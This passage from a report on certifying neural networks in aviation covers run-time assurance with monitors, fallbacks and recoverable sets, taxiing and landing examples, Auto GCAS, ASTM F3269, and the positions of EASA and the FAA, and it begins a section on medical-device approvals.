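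| Monitor | What existing standards could cover | What would need other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude, speed, position | Limits, code and sensors | That the network performs well within the limits |
| Brightness, edges | The calculation and the comparison with a limit | That the limit separates usable from unusable images |
| Internal values | The comparison with stored ranges | That values within the ranges indicate a right answer |
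| Learned uncertainty | The comparison with a limit | That σ is right, especially on unfamiliar images |
| Consistency of corners | The geometry and the threshold | That σ is right and the errors are not strongly correlated |

The last column is longest for the monitors that depend most on the network. But the monitors that are easiest to assure would not have detected the taped lens, because altitude, speed and angle were all normal. An applicant would probably use both condition monitors, to enforce the approved limits, and output monitors, to catch some of the errors that occur within those limits. A wrong answer can still pass both if it is consistent and arises under approved conditions. To estimate how often this happens, the applicant would again need representative data from operation. *LARD 2.0* (2026) observes that studies of camera-based landing typically use private data or a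 single simulator and rarely describe their ODD in detail, so the published results can't be used for that estimate.

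## Conservative fallbacks and the switch to them

A monitor's alarm prevents harm only if something safe can take over from the network. Engineers therefore give the network a fallback, which is a simpler and more conservative function or procedure, such as braking to a stop. They also add a switch that hands control to the fallback. If the switch always acts early enough for the fallback to keep the aircraft safe, the aircraft stays safe however the network responds to an unfamiliar input.

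### The Simplex design

The design that aviation engineers now usually call run-time assurance combines a complex function that nobody can fully verify, a trusted backup, and a trusted monitor that switches between them. In *ASTM F3269*, a paper about the industry standard with that number, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the design to 1998, when control engineers proposed it under the name Simplex.

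The monitor can't wait until something has gone wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but nothing can prevent the crash. They distinguish the allowed states, here all those in which the car has not hit the wall, from the smaller set of states in which it can still stop. They call this smaller set the safe set. It is also known as the recoverable set R:

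R = { x : if the backup takes over in state x, the system stays in allowed states from then on }.

The monitor predicts the next state under the network's command and applies a simple rule, given in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022):

- if the predicted state lies in R, the network's command goes through;
- otherwise, the backup's command replaces it.

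Suppose the system starts in R. A command that keeps it in R is safe. If a command would take it out of R, the backup takes over while the system is still inside, and by the definition of R, the backup can keep the system in allowed states from there. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the system never leaves R.

This argument does not depend on the network's weights, its training data or the probability of any input. The system will stay in R even if the network issues absurd commands when it snows, and engineers can retrain the network without repeating the safety proof. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless warn that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. A poor network would trigger the backup constantly, and the aircraft would then do little of its intended work.

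### Stopping a taxiing aircraft

Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway at 10 m/s, and the backup is a conventional function that applies the brakes. It needs 1 s to react and then slows the aircraft at 2 m/s². For speed v, reaction time t and braking a, the stopping distance is

vt + v²/2a = 10 + 25 = 35 m.

The recoverable set contains every combination of speed and distance from which the aircraft can stop before reaching the nearest obstacle. At 10 m/s, the switch must act at least 35 m from the obstacle. If it acts at 30 m, the aircraft hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

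The 35 m figure is based on the aircraft keeping a constant speed while the backup reacts. But the network still controls the aircraft during that second, and since nobody trusts it, engineers have to assume it gives the worst possible command. They also have to allow for slippery surfaces and imprecise sensors.

| Assumption | Distance at which the switch must act |
|---|---|
| Constant speed for 1 s, then braking at 2 m/s² | 35 m |
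| Measured distance may be 5 m too long | 40 m |
| Network accelerates at 1 m/s² during the reaction time | 41 m |
| Slippery surface, braking at only 1 m/s² | 60 m |
| All three problems together | 76 m |

The formula also gives a maximum speed. If a radar detects obstacles only within 30 m, the aircraft must taxi at no more than about 9.1 m/s, even under the favourable assumptions in the first row.

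All these calculations require the distance to the obstacle. A radar or laser scanner could measure it independently, but if the network's camera is the only sensor for obstacles, the proof covers only those that the network reports accurately and early enough. If the network overlooks a tow truck, the monitor has no distance to compare with 35 m, and the aircraft hits the truck even though the brakes work and the formula is correct. The risk of a collision then depends again on how often the network misses an obstacle, which nobody can bound for unfamiliar images.

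### Recoverable sets without a formula

The state of an aircraft in flight is more complicated. It includes position, speed, attitude and rates of turn, and engineers rarely have a simple formula for the recoverable set. They can instead calculate in advance a region that the aircraft provably never leaves under the backup's control. This region is often much smaller than the true recoverable set, and for complex systems the calculation may be intractable.

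Alternatively, an onboard computer can repeatedly simulate the recovery manoeuvre during the flight. It checks that every simulated state is allowed and that the manoeuvre ends in a region known to be safe indefinitely. For a ground vehicle this may be a standstill, for an aeroplane a circle in clear air, and for a spacecraft a safe orbit. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. Hobbs and colleagues add that checking a finite number of moments does not strictly prove that the manoeuvre is safe between them.

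Both methods rely on a model of the aircraft. If ice on the wings makes the real aircraft climb more slowly than the model, the computed recoverable set is too large and the switch acts too late. Engineers can include a range of disturbances in the model and require the recovery to succeed for all of them. A wider range makes the recoverable set smaller, so the backup intervenes more often.

The intervention can be partial. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that change the network's command only as much as needed to keep the system in the safe set. Near the limit, such a filter might reduce a command for full acceleration to half.

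### Five premises

The guarantee depends on five premises:

1. **A safe backup exists.** It has to work wherever the network operates.
2. **The system knows its state without the network.** This includes every quantity that the monitor needs for its decision.
3. **The alarm comes in time.** Delays in sensors, computers and brakes all count.
4. **Frequent switching is itself safe.** Neither the changeover nor repeated use of the backup may create a new danger.
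5. **The network and its protection do not fail together.**

Nagarajan and colleagues describe how to check for gaps in protection. For each condition in which the complex function is supposed to operate, designers ask whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can respond to it. If either is missing, they must develop it or prohibit operation in that condition. The backup doesn't always have to save the aircraft. In ALAADy, a DLR study of cargo drones over thinly populated land, the system ends the flight if the drone crosses a set boundary, so that it cannot reach a populated area.

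Switching can become dangerous if the system returns control to the network as soon as the aircraft is back in the recoverable set. The network may repeat the command that caused the problem, and control then switches back and forth between the network and the backup. To prevent this, engineers can keep the backup in control until the aircraft meets a stricter condition, such as coming to a complete stop.

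The last premise has the largest effect on the numbers. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the protection fails on one in a million of the occasions when it is needed. If the failures are independent, the accident rate is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour,

which is the tolerable rate for a catastrophic failure. But if 1% of the dangerous commands occur in conditions that also disable the protection, such as fog that blinds both the network's camera and the monitor's, the rate is at least 10⁻⁵, or ten thousand times higher. Making the backup more reliable in clear weather would not improve this figure.

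### A flight controller

The premises fit best when a network controls the aircraft's movement but does not have to interpret the outside world. Suppose a network adjusts the control surfaces to save fuel, with a conventional autopilot as the backup. Ordinary sensors measure speed, altitude and attitude. Engineers know how to design and approve the autopilot, and they can choose limits on speed and bank angle that leave the autopilot enough time to recover the aircraft.

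The two controllers are still not fully independent. Both may use the same airspeed sensor and will usually move the same control surfaces, so a blocked sensor or a jammed actuator can make both fail. Circling in clear air is also safe only until the fuel runs out, so the backup must be able to land the aircraft or hand it to someone who can.

Nagarajan and colleagues give a more ambitious example, contributed by a software specialist at the FAA, in which a learned autopilot for small aircraft keeps adapting during flight. A conventional recovery function is the first backup and the pilot is the second. Because adapting changes the autopilot's weights, tests or proofs completed before take-off would no longer cover it, but the switch's guarantee would still apply.

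### A landing guided by camera

A network that guides a landing often leaves several premises unmet, although it has an obvious backup. The aircraft can go around, which means adding thrust, climbing away and trying again. Suppose it descends at 3.5 m/s, needs 1 s to react and then accelerates upwards at 1 m/s². It loses

3.5 + 3.5²/2 ≈ 9.6 m

before it starts to climb. Below that height it will touch the ground whatever the backup does. That is harmless on the runway but not beside it, so the monitor has to know by then whether the aircraft is lined up.

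An altimeter gives the height but not the sideways position. A radio landing aid or satellite navigation could provide the sideways position, but if the camera is there to replace those signals, the monitor can check that position only against the network's own outputs. Even with the corner check from Valentin and colleagues, the monitor would accept wrong corners that are consistent with each other.

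Switching too often is also a problem. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, three monitors together rejected 40.8% of the images, so an aircraft that went around after every rejected image would seldom land. Designers could make the system wait for several rejections in a row, but the aircraft descends another 3.5 m during each second of waiting. Fog that causes one go-around will probably cause the next too. The complete backup therefore includes enough fuel to reach another airport and a way to land there without the network.

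### Handing over to the pilot

In many designs, the pilot is the fallback. A pilot can use information that no monitor has, such as the view from the window, and does not depend on the network's weights. But the handover takes time. If the pilot of the taxiing aircraft needs 5 s instead of 1 s to start braking, the switch must happen at 75 m instead of 35 m. On the approach, the same delay increases the height lost before the climb from 9.6 m to 23.6 m. The 5 s is only an illustration, and an applicant would have to measure the reaction times of pilots who are busy with something else and do not expect a failure.

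Surprise can also lead to a wrong response. EASA expects users to come to rely on dependable AI systems without fully understanding their limits, and says they may lack the training to recognise a failure. Pilots could therefore become less effective backups as networks improve, because they get less practice. The problem predates learned components. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The blocked sensors also left the pilots without reliable airspeed readings, which made their task harder. They stalled the aircraft and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died.

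In its concept paper, EASA asks for systems that diagnose a failure, report it to the user, propose a solution and help carry it out. This helps when the user has minutes to respond, but a pilot ten metres above the ground has no time to read a diagnosis. In its paper for the September 2026 aviation conference, EASA cautions that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

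### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned of the altitude, and the instructor called three times over the radio. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use this case to introduce run-time assurance. The student pilot was the unverified main controller, and the same turn incapacitated the pilot and endangered the aircraft.

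Auto GCAS gets the aircraft's position from GPS and the shape of the ground from a stored terrain database, so it does not depend on what the pilot perceives. It continually predicts the path a recovery manoeuvre would take and starts the manoeuvre at the last moment. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, lists as a design rule that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Late activation keeps needless interventions rare but leaves little margin for errors in the position or terrain data.

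The system has a good operational record. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, also undated, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, perhaps because it includes a later case. For comparison, an Air Force tester quoted by DefenceTalk counted 34 F-16s flown into the ground between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

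These cases show that a switch and a backup can work in real emergencies, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them without also counting the times when the system should have acted and did not. Even if there had been exactly twelve emergencies and the system had succeeded in all of them, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 22% of emergencies. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such fatal accidents.

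For neural networks, the system is a stronger precedent for the design than for any particular use. It protects against terrain, which is fixed and mapped, unlike a truck on a taxiway. The approval was also military, so it does not bind the FAA or EASA.

### ASTM F3269

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published the first edition of F3269 in 2017, for unmanned aircraft with functions too complex for conventional assurance, and the second in 2021. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to draft the second edition and include an FAA employee, its main requirement is that applicants determine the assurance level the complex function would need and develop the monitor, switch and backup to that level. If an error in the function could be catastrophic, all three need level A, but the function itself may remain unassured.

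The drafters also bar the trusted parts from directly using "unassured" data, which must first pass through a trusted component that checks its validity and consistency. In the taxiing example, the distance the network reports would be unassured. Without a second source of data, the component could reject an impossible value but could not detect that the network had missed a truck.

ASTM (2021) presents run-time assurance as an "alternative to design-time assurance" and expects the standard to provide a means of accepting functions that have been difficult to certify. The same edition notes that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. ASTM was hoping for recognition, and the FAA specialist's contribution does not commit the agency. Formal acceptance by the FAA or EASA is unconfirmed, so the standard cannot clearly be placed at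 step 1.

### Assurance levels by architecture

Civil aviation already gives applicants some credit for a protective architecture. Under ARP4754B, the industry standard for developing aircraft and systems, if a catastrophic failure requires errors in two independent functions, the applicant may develop one at assurance level A and the other at level C, or both at level B. For a hazardous failure, the choices are B and D, or C and C. The applicant must show that the functions are independent, meaning that a single mistake in requirements or design cannot affect both.

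Suppose a taxiing collision would be catastrophic. With independent brakes and obstacle sensors at level A, the steering function could be at level C. Under F3269, it could have no assurance level at all. This matters if the steering function is a neural network, because level C still requires evidence about the network's data, training and performance.

EASA's concept paper names ARP4754B, "with adaptation", as a basis for assigning levels down to the AI/ML constituent. But MOC-SA-01-1 does not allow a reduced level for items within a constituent, so a guard placed there can't justify a lower level for the network. If the system has several constituents, the safety analysis may assign them different levels.

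The wording does not make clear whether the ban applies when a conventional backup is outside the constituent. Read literally, the ban covers only items inside the constituent, so the level C steering function with level A brakes might be allowed. That design would also comply with EASA's current exclusion of learned components at levels A and B. An applicant would need EASA's agreement to this reading before relying on it.

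### EASA's safety risk mitigation

EASA deals with fallbacks most directly in section C.5 of the concept paper, under the name "AI safety risk mitigation". It expects that applicants will not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective on learning assurance and explainability. Under objective SRM-01, the applicant decides whether the remaining risk requires another layer of protection. EASA considers that layer more likely to be needed when the component contributes to critical functions or has more authority, and also asks applicants to consider any in-service experience.

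Objective SRM-02 requires the applicant to establish that layer. EASA suggests monitoring the component's output, making the AI-based system passive when necessary and recovering through "a traditional backup system (e.g. safety net)". Here "safety net" means the backup, not a network with a correction table. Where relevant, users may also be able to switch the function off, so that wrong outputs do not distract them. The safety assessment must cover the added protection and may require it to be independent of the learned component.

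This puts the design at step 3 of acceptance. EASA lets the extra layer make up for incomplete learning assurance or explainability, but not for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or the ethics-based assessment. For example, an applicant who has not analysed what happens when the camera fails can't fill that gap by adding a backup.

The 2026 draft may give fallbacks a larger role. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 would let an applicant lower the required assurance level by one if the AI demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most severe failure conditions. The post also describes an independent "operational oversight system" that would replace a human supervisor. To protect a landing, such a system would need its own way to locate the runway.

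## What aviation authorities have accepted so far

No technique described so far has clearly reached step 1 of acceptance for neural networks, at which an authority recognises the technique in a rule or a published means of compliance. The texts that could change this are still drafts. Until they take effect, manufacturers have to agree on their evidence with the authority for each project.

### Four texts and their legal force

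EASA sorts AI systems into three levels by how they share work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person and may make decisions automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E.

| Text | Date | Legal force | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
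| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance, not binding | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposed specifications, no force until EASA adopts them | AI built from data, at Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft of non-binding guidance | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Voluntary industry standard | Models trained on labelled data and then frozen, up to assurance level C |

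EASA may refer to Issue 02 in a certification review item for a single project, and if it turns an objective into a special condition, that applicant has to comply. Objective DA-02 lists the minimum requirements that an applicant should write down for a learned component, including monitoring of the ODD and detection of OOD input data. EASA does not set a detection rate.

The 2025 notice is the first step towards formal rules. The AI Act, which prompted the notice, sets requirements for high-risk AI and amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA proposes "detailed specifications", which are technical standards that it adopts itself and that rank below EU regulations. According to the regulatory team of the training company CAE, as reported by Halldale, the requirements are high-level and independent of any technology, and do not amend the rules for particular sectors. A second proposal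 will amend those rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as its planned date, but AVweb reported in September 2026 that it was still to come. EASA lists the rules it may change, including those for air traffic services, aerodromes and crew licences, and all related certification specifications.

Proposed Issue 03 completes EASA's planned series of concept papers. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards instead of labelled examples, and symbolic AI draws conclusions from explicit rules or stored knowledge. A developer can train a reinforcement learning controller in a simulator, freeze its weights so that it doesn't keep learning in service, and install it like any other network. But the training data depend on what the controller tried, so it is harder to say which situations they cover.

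ED-324 / ARP6983 is the text most likely to give applicants a method they can rely on in advance. Authorities could recognise it as they do DO-178C. In its August 2025 slides, the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee planned to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still listed it as a draft in early December 2026, with a target date of 31 December and a committee meeting on 7 December. Separate documents with supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027, along with an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

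The first issue of the standard leaves out information security and human factors. Applicants still have to analyse how severe a failure of the function would be, and they cannot use the standard if the result calls for a level above C.

### Why EASA stops at level C

Issue 02 sets a similar limit. EASA "will initially accept only applications" whose learned components contain no item at assurance level A or B. For air traffic systems, which use two other scales, it excludes software assurance levels (SWAL) 1 and 2 and assurance levels (AL) 1 to 3. EASA's limit differs from the draft standard's when the scales are compared using EASA's own table.

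| Airborne level | Air traffic levels | EASA, Issue 02 | Draft ED-324 / ARP6983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | SWAL 1, AL 1 | Excluded | Excluded |
| B | AL 2 | Excluded | Excluded |
| C | SWAL 2, AL 3 | Airborne allowed, air traffic excluded | Covered |
| – | SWAL 3, AL 4 | Allowed | Covered |
| D | SWAL 4, AL 5 | Allowed | Covered |

EASA is therefore stricter with air traffic systems than with aircraft, and gives no separate reason. A supplier could follow the finished standard for a SWAL 2 system and still find that EASA would not accept it under Issue 02.

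The limit depends on the harm a system could cause, not on how independently it acts. EASA notes that even a Level 1 system, which only assists, may be safety-critical. For example, a landing aid would need assurance level A if a crew relied on it in fog and a wrong position could lead to a crash, unless independent protection justified a lower level.

EASA gives two reasons for the limit: operational experience with its guidance is limited, and some challenging objectives that apply at the highest levels still lack means of compliance. It will revisit the limit "when experience with AI/ML techniques has been gained".

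Operating experience alone could not remove the limit, at least for level A. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have to fly for 1,000 years without a failure to support the tolerable rate, and those hours would count only for that network in that kind of operation. Conventional software reaches level A through development assurance instead, so the missing means of compliance are a more serious obstacle for networks than the lack of experience. Experience could still help EASA find out which methods detect real faults.

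EASA's announcements of the 2025 notice and of Proposed Issue 03 do not mention the limit, so it is unconfirmed whether the newer texts keep it. Indirect evidence suggests that learned components still cannot be certified at levels A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the standards committee, in which authorities take part, had not agreed on even initial guidance for those levels. If EASA kept the limit but adopted the one-level reduction reported from Proposed Issue 03, some functions that now need level B, but none that need level A, could qualify at level C.

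### The FAA's position

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a strategy and imposes no requirements. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for trained networks, but considers its detailed guidance for software and complex hardware inadequate, mainly because traceability is lost. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". For air traffic, the FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, which Congress ordered in 2018, found that existing software practices do not account for learning from data.

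The roadmap's most important distinction is between learned and learning AI. Learned AI is trained beforehand and does not change in operation, so the FAA can assess the exact version that will fly. Developers may collect data in service and train a new version, but each update needs its own safety assurance before use. This limits how quickly they can correct a weakness that appears in service.

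Learning AI keeps changing in operation. A network used for weeks in clear weather might, for example, adapt in a way that makes it perform worse in snow. Nobody can assess every version, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats such systems as a lower-priority research topic and suggests that they may need new regulations, such as active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

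A frozen network can also become unreliable when its operating conditions change. The FAA expects developers to consider the range of conditions over the product's whole life. If operations later depart from that range, the FAA would handle the problem through continued operational safety, the programme by which it and manufacturers respond to problems in aircraft in service. Somebody must first notice the change, so the programme protects against gradual shifts better than against a single unfamiliar image during a landing.

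The FAA wants to gain experience where less is at stake. It calls the range of risk that society accepts the "safety continuum", with scheduled passenger flights at the strict end and experimental aircraft and small drones at the other. Level D may be appropriate for a system on a small drone even if its failure could cause loss of control, whereas the same failure on an airliner would normally be catastrophic and call for level A. The same network could therefore build up flight hours on drones long before it could control an airliner, though its inputs would differ because drones fly lower and slower.

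In its roadmap, the FAA planned a draft policy statement and a draft policy memo for the end of 2024, and position papers on specific uses for early 2026. It set no date for an advisory circular, the type of document that would place a method at step 1. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the agency has completed the memo or the position papers. In 2024, the FAA also estimated that harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems "might be possible in three to five years", or between 2027 and 2029.

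Until such policy exists, the FAA uses issue papers. A February 2026 bill before the U.S. Congress would require the FAA to publish a plan to improve its issue papers, use industry standards as much as possible, and create stable policy.

The FAA is also studying a different way to organise the evidence, called the Overarching Properties. An applicant would argue that the system has three properties instead of completing a fixed list of activities:

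- intent: the stated behaviour is what the system's users need;
- correctness: the system behaves as stated under foreseeable conditions;
- innocuity: anything else the system does has no unacceptable effect.

The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Much of the OOD problem concerns innocuity, because a network's response to an unfamiliar image is often behaviour that nobody specified. In an FAA research report, Paul, Prince and colleagues tried the approach on a system that uses AI to help align an aircraft with a runway. They built arguments from explicit premises and assessed safety at several levels of the system to find failure conditions specific to AI. Making the premises explicit makes them easier to criticise, but an argument about innocuity still needs evidence for each one.

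### Where the two authorities differ

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's approach as "top-down" and the FAA's as "bottom-up". EASA published general objectives first and is testing them in projects, while the FAA starts with individual projects and intends to generalise later. Under both authorities, the first products are small functions with frozen weights at low assurance levels. Neither authority relaxes its requirements when a network is only one part of a larger system.

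They differ more in the evidence they emphasise. EASA gives great weight to how developers chose the data, trained the model and recorded each step, and the draft standard follows the same idea. The FAA is concerned that the standard pays too much attention to this process and too little to the finished model. In meetings with industry, it described six characteristics on which applicants should base requirements for each system:

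- precision, or how closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data;
- behaviour, both for inputs inside the ODD and for inputs outside it;
- expected error in use;
- level of confidence, a statistical assessment of how good an output is;
- sensitivity to small changes in the input;
- completeness of the data over the valid inputs.

The second item requires an applicant to consider what the network does outside its ODD. If a runway-finding network's ODD ends at 3,000 feet, the applicant would also need to examine its outputs above that height. This addresses inputs outside the approved conditions more directly than a review of the training process does. The solar farm that looks like a runway is inside the ODD, so this item does not address it unless the applicant thought to include such scenes when checking completeness.

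EASA also has reservations about the draft. It wants the standard to cover both aircraft and air traffic systems and to follow the learned component from beginning to end, and it worries that the standard may come too late for its rulemaking. If the authorities recognise different methods, manufacturers will have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost could make some projects uneconomic, including ones that would improve safety. They recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the agreement under which the United States and the EU accept each other's findings. They work for companies that would benefit, but duplicated evidence is a problem for any supplier that sells on both sides of the Atlantic.

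### Approvals, applications and demonstrations

The clearest acceptance on record is the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on the network that recommends a cruising altitude. The agreement is an approved issue paper, number SP06883WI-Q, that settles how Collins may show compliance under several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. It does not approve a finished product, and Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report whether or when equipment with the network entered service.

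The account mentions no OOD detector. Because the network replaces an existing algorithm, engineers can use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for as many test inputs as they like, including unusual ones. They have no such algorithm for testing a network that processes camera images. The case is therefore a useful precedent for compact networks that imitate a known calculation, but a weak one for perception.

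In Europe, the public record consists mainly of applications for approval. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) stated that the agency was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported applications from several aircraft manufacturers and equipment suppliers, and expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Those approvals remain unconfirmed. EASA's September 2026 summary of its AI work named no approved system and described aviation uses of AI, including assistance to aircrew, as "already being explored". These accounts do not describe what the special conditions require, so how they treat OOD inputs is unknown.

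Demonstrations are more common. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* describes flight tests of a network that guides small aircraft to a runway, as a backup for GPS and other navigation systems. The network identified runways from its training data and some that were new to it. Success on new runways is evidence that the network generalises, but it doesn't show how the network handles scenes unlike any in its training data. One aim of the project was to assess learning assurance as a basis for future FAA policy, and the published report is not an approval. EASA's selection of ten systems from 50 entries for a competition at its September 2026 conference is not an approval either. The ten include a cockpit aid that helps crews compare options.

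Two other kinds of system do not show that authorities have approved neural networks, though they can look like approvals. The first is the collision-avoidance standard ACAS X, which the FAA's roadmap cites as an existing use of machine learning. Its advisories come from calculated tables, and the networks that compress those tables are research prototypes. The second is AI that authorities use themselves. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reports that members of a House committee want the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA assessed the tool's risks. The FAA runs US air traffic control as well as regulating aviation, so its decision to use a tool does not show what evidence it would accept from a manufacturer. The tool is also described only as "AI-driven", which does not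 necessarily mean that it contains a neural network.

### Why acceptance is slow

Engineers and authorities commonly give four explanations: there is no agreed measure of success, the allowed failure rates are very low, there is too little service experience, and work on standards is slow.

The lack of an agreed measure affects every assurance level. EASA asks for bounds, robustness tests and monitoring but leaves most of the numbers to the applicant, and the FAA lists characteristics without general thresholds. The standards committee's slides contain two views that are in some tension. They describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which implies that some errors are tolerable, but they also treat a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. If a network misplaces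 the runway in one image out of 10,000, the applicant has to show under the first view that the aircraft can tolerate this rate, while under the second it's unclear whether the network is correct at all. An applicant can settle this with an authority for one project, as Collins did, but has to start the discussion without knowing what the authority will accept.

The very low failure targets justify caution at levels A and B, but they do not explain delays at levels C and D, where testing can support the tolerable failure rates if the test inputs represent operation. For a camera network, representative inputs are harder to obtain than enough hours of testing, because 300,000 hours of recordings can still contain no snow.

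The lack of service experience is partly a circular problem, because an authority wants experience before approval and a product gains most of its experience afterwards. The FAA's use of drones and experimental aircraft is one way to gain experience earlier. A manufacturer could also run a network on ordinary flights and record its outputs without acting on them. This would show how often unfamiliar inputs occur, a figure missing from several arguments for OOD detectors, but not how pilots respond to the network's advice.

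Standards work has been slow. The joint committee's first ballot in 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and if the committee meets its current target, the standard's first issue will have taken seven years. The delay mainly means that each applicant has to negotiate separately. It does not prevent a first approval, since the FAA agreed to Collins's method without the standard. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still recommended developing new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

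EASA noted in its 2023 roadmap that aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, such as expert systems, whose rules people write and can inspect. This suggests that the difficulty lies more in the evidence for learned functions than in a general reluctance to approve automation.

### Developers' replies

Developers answer that authorities could proceed faster with narrow functions. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a report on an industry panel, one speaker describes an aircraft that stopped for an unexpected object on a taxiway without pilot action. Such a function could prevent accidents even if it missed some objects, as long as the pilot kept watching. The argument is reasonable for a function that only adds protection, but it is weaker if crews begin to rely on the function or if the function brakes for objects that are not there.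 A single successful stop is also almost no evidence of how often the system would fail.

*Certified Machine Learning-Based Avionics* (2024) presents autonomous flight as a continuation of the trend in which digital systems made the flight engineer unnecessary in the 1980s. That history does show that authorities will let machines take over work from crews. But engineers could trace the earlier systems to written requirements, and neural networks lack that kind of evidence.

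The strongest reply is that human pilots do not meet such bounds either, and nobody asks them to prove an error rate of one in a billion. They pass examinations and flight tests, and authorities then trust them in conditions that no examiner has tested. In the 1960s estimate behind the one-in-a-billion figure, aircraft systems caused only a tenth of severe accidents. The rest, about 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, had other causes, including crew errors.

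If a network that replaced a human task had to match only that rate, 3.3 million failure-free hours would be enough to show with 95% confidence that it did. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly those hours in about 13 months, compared with 1,000 years for the level A rate. Airline flying is much safer now, so a current target would be stricter. A target ten times stricter would take the same fleet about 11 years.

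This is a good argument against demanding 10⁻⁹ from every learned function regardless of what it replaces, but it does not justify approving a network on the basis of a pilot's flight test. That test works for pilots because examiners know a great deal about people. A pilot who lands well at several airports will almost certainly recognise a runway under snow, while a network with the same test results may not. Pilots also differ from one another, so one of the two on an airliner can correct the other's mistake, whereas every copy of a network makes the same mistake on the same input.

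The FAA also rejects the comparison because one of its roadmap's principles is to avoid personification and treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". AI malfunctions differently from humans and can't be responsible for anything. When a machine takes over a pilot's task, responsibility passes to the designer, who has to show that the machine is acceptable. EASA is somewhat more open to the idea. In Issue 02, it mentions "licensing" an AI-based agent as a possibility "in a wider horizon", but doesn't specify what the examination would contain.

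EASA accepts part of the developers' case. In its September 2026 paper, it wrote that some AI applications deliver "a demonstrable safety benefit", but insisted that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". To demonstrate such a benefit, an applicant would need data on how often crews make a given error and how often the network makes it under the same conditions. Both kinds of data are scarce for unfamiliar conditions.

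## Medical devices, cars and machinery

Authorities outside aviation have approved learned systems whose errors can cause blindness or death, without requiring a proven limit on errors for OOD inputs. They restrict where and on whom each system may be used, test it in realistic conditions, expect it to withhold a result or stop operating when it cannot handle the situation, and rely on manufacturers to monitor it in service.

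### An eye test that can decline to answer

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the United States. An applicant states the device's intended use, which covers its purpose, patients and operators, and provides evidence for that use only. These limits work much like an operational design domain (ODD).

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device in any field of medicine to make a diagnostic decision without a clinician reading the images. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. It is intended for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. The FDA also authorised it for use with only one camera model, which excludes images from cameras the developers never tested.

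*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the study behind the decision. Ten primary-care practices enrolled 900 people between January and July 2017. The staff who operated the device had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. A certified photographer then took a second set of images of each person, covering more than twice as much of the retina. Three expert readers graded this second set without seeing the device's results.

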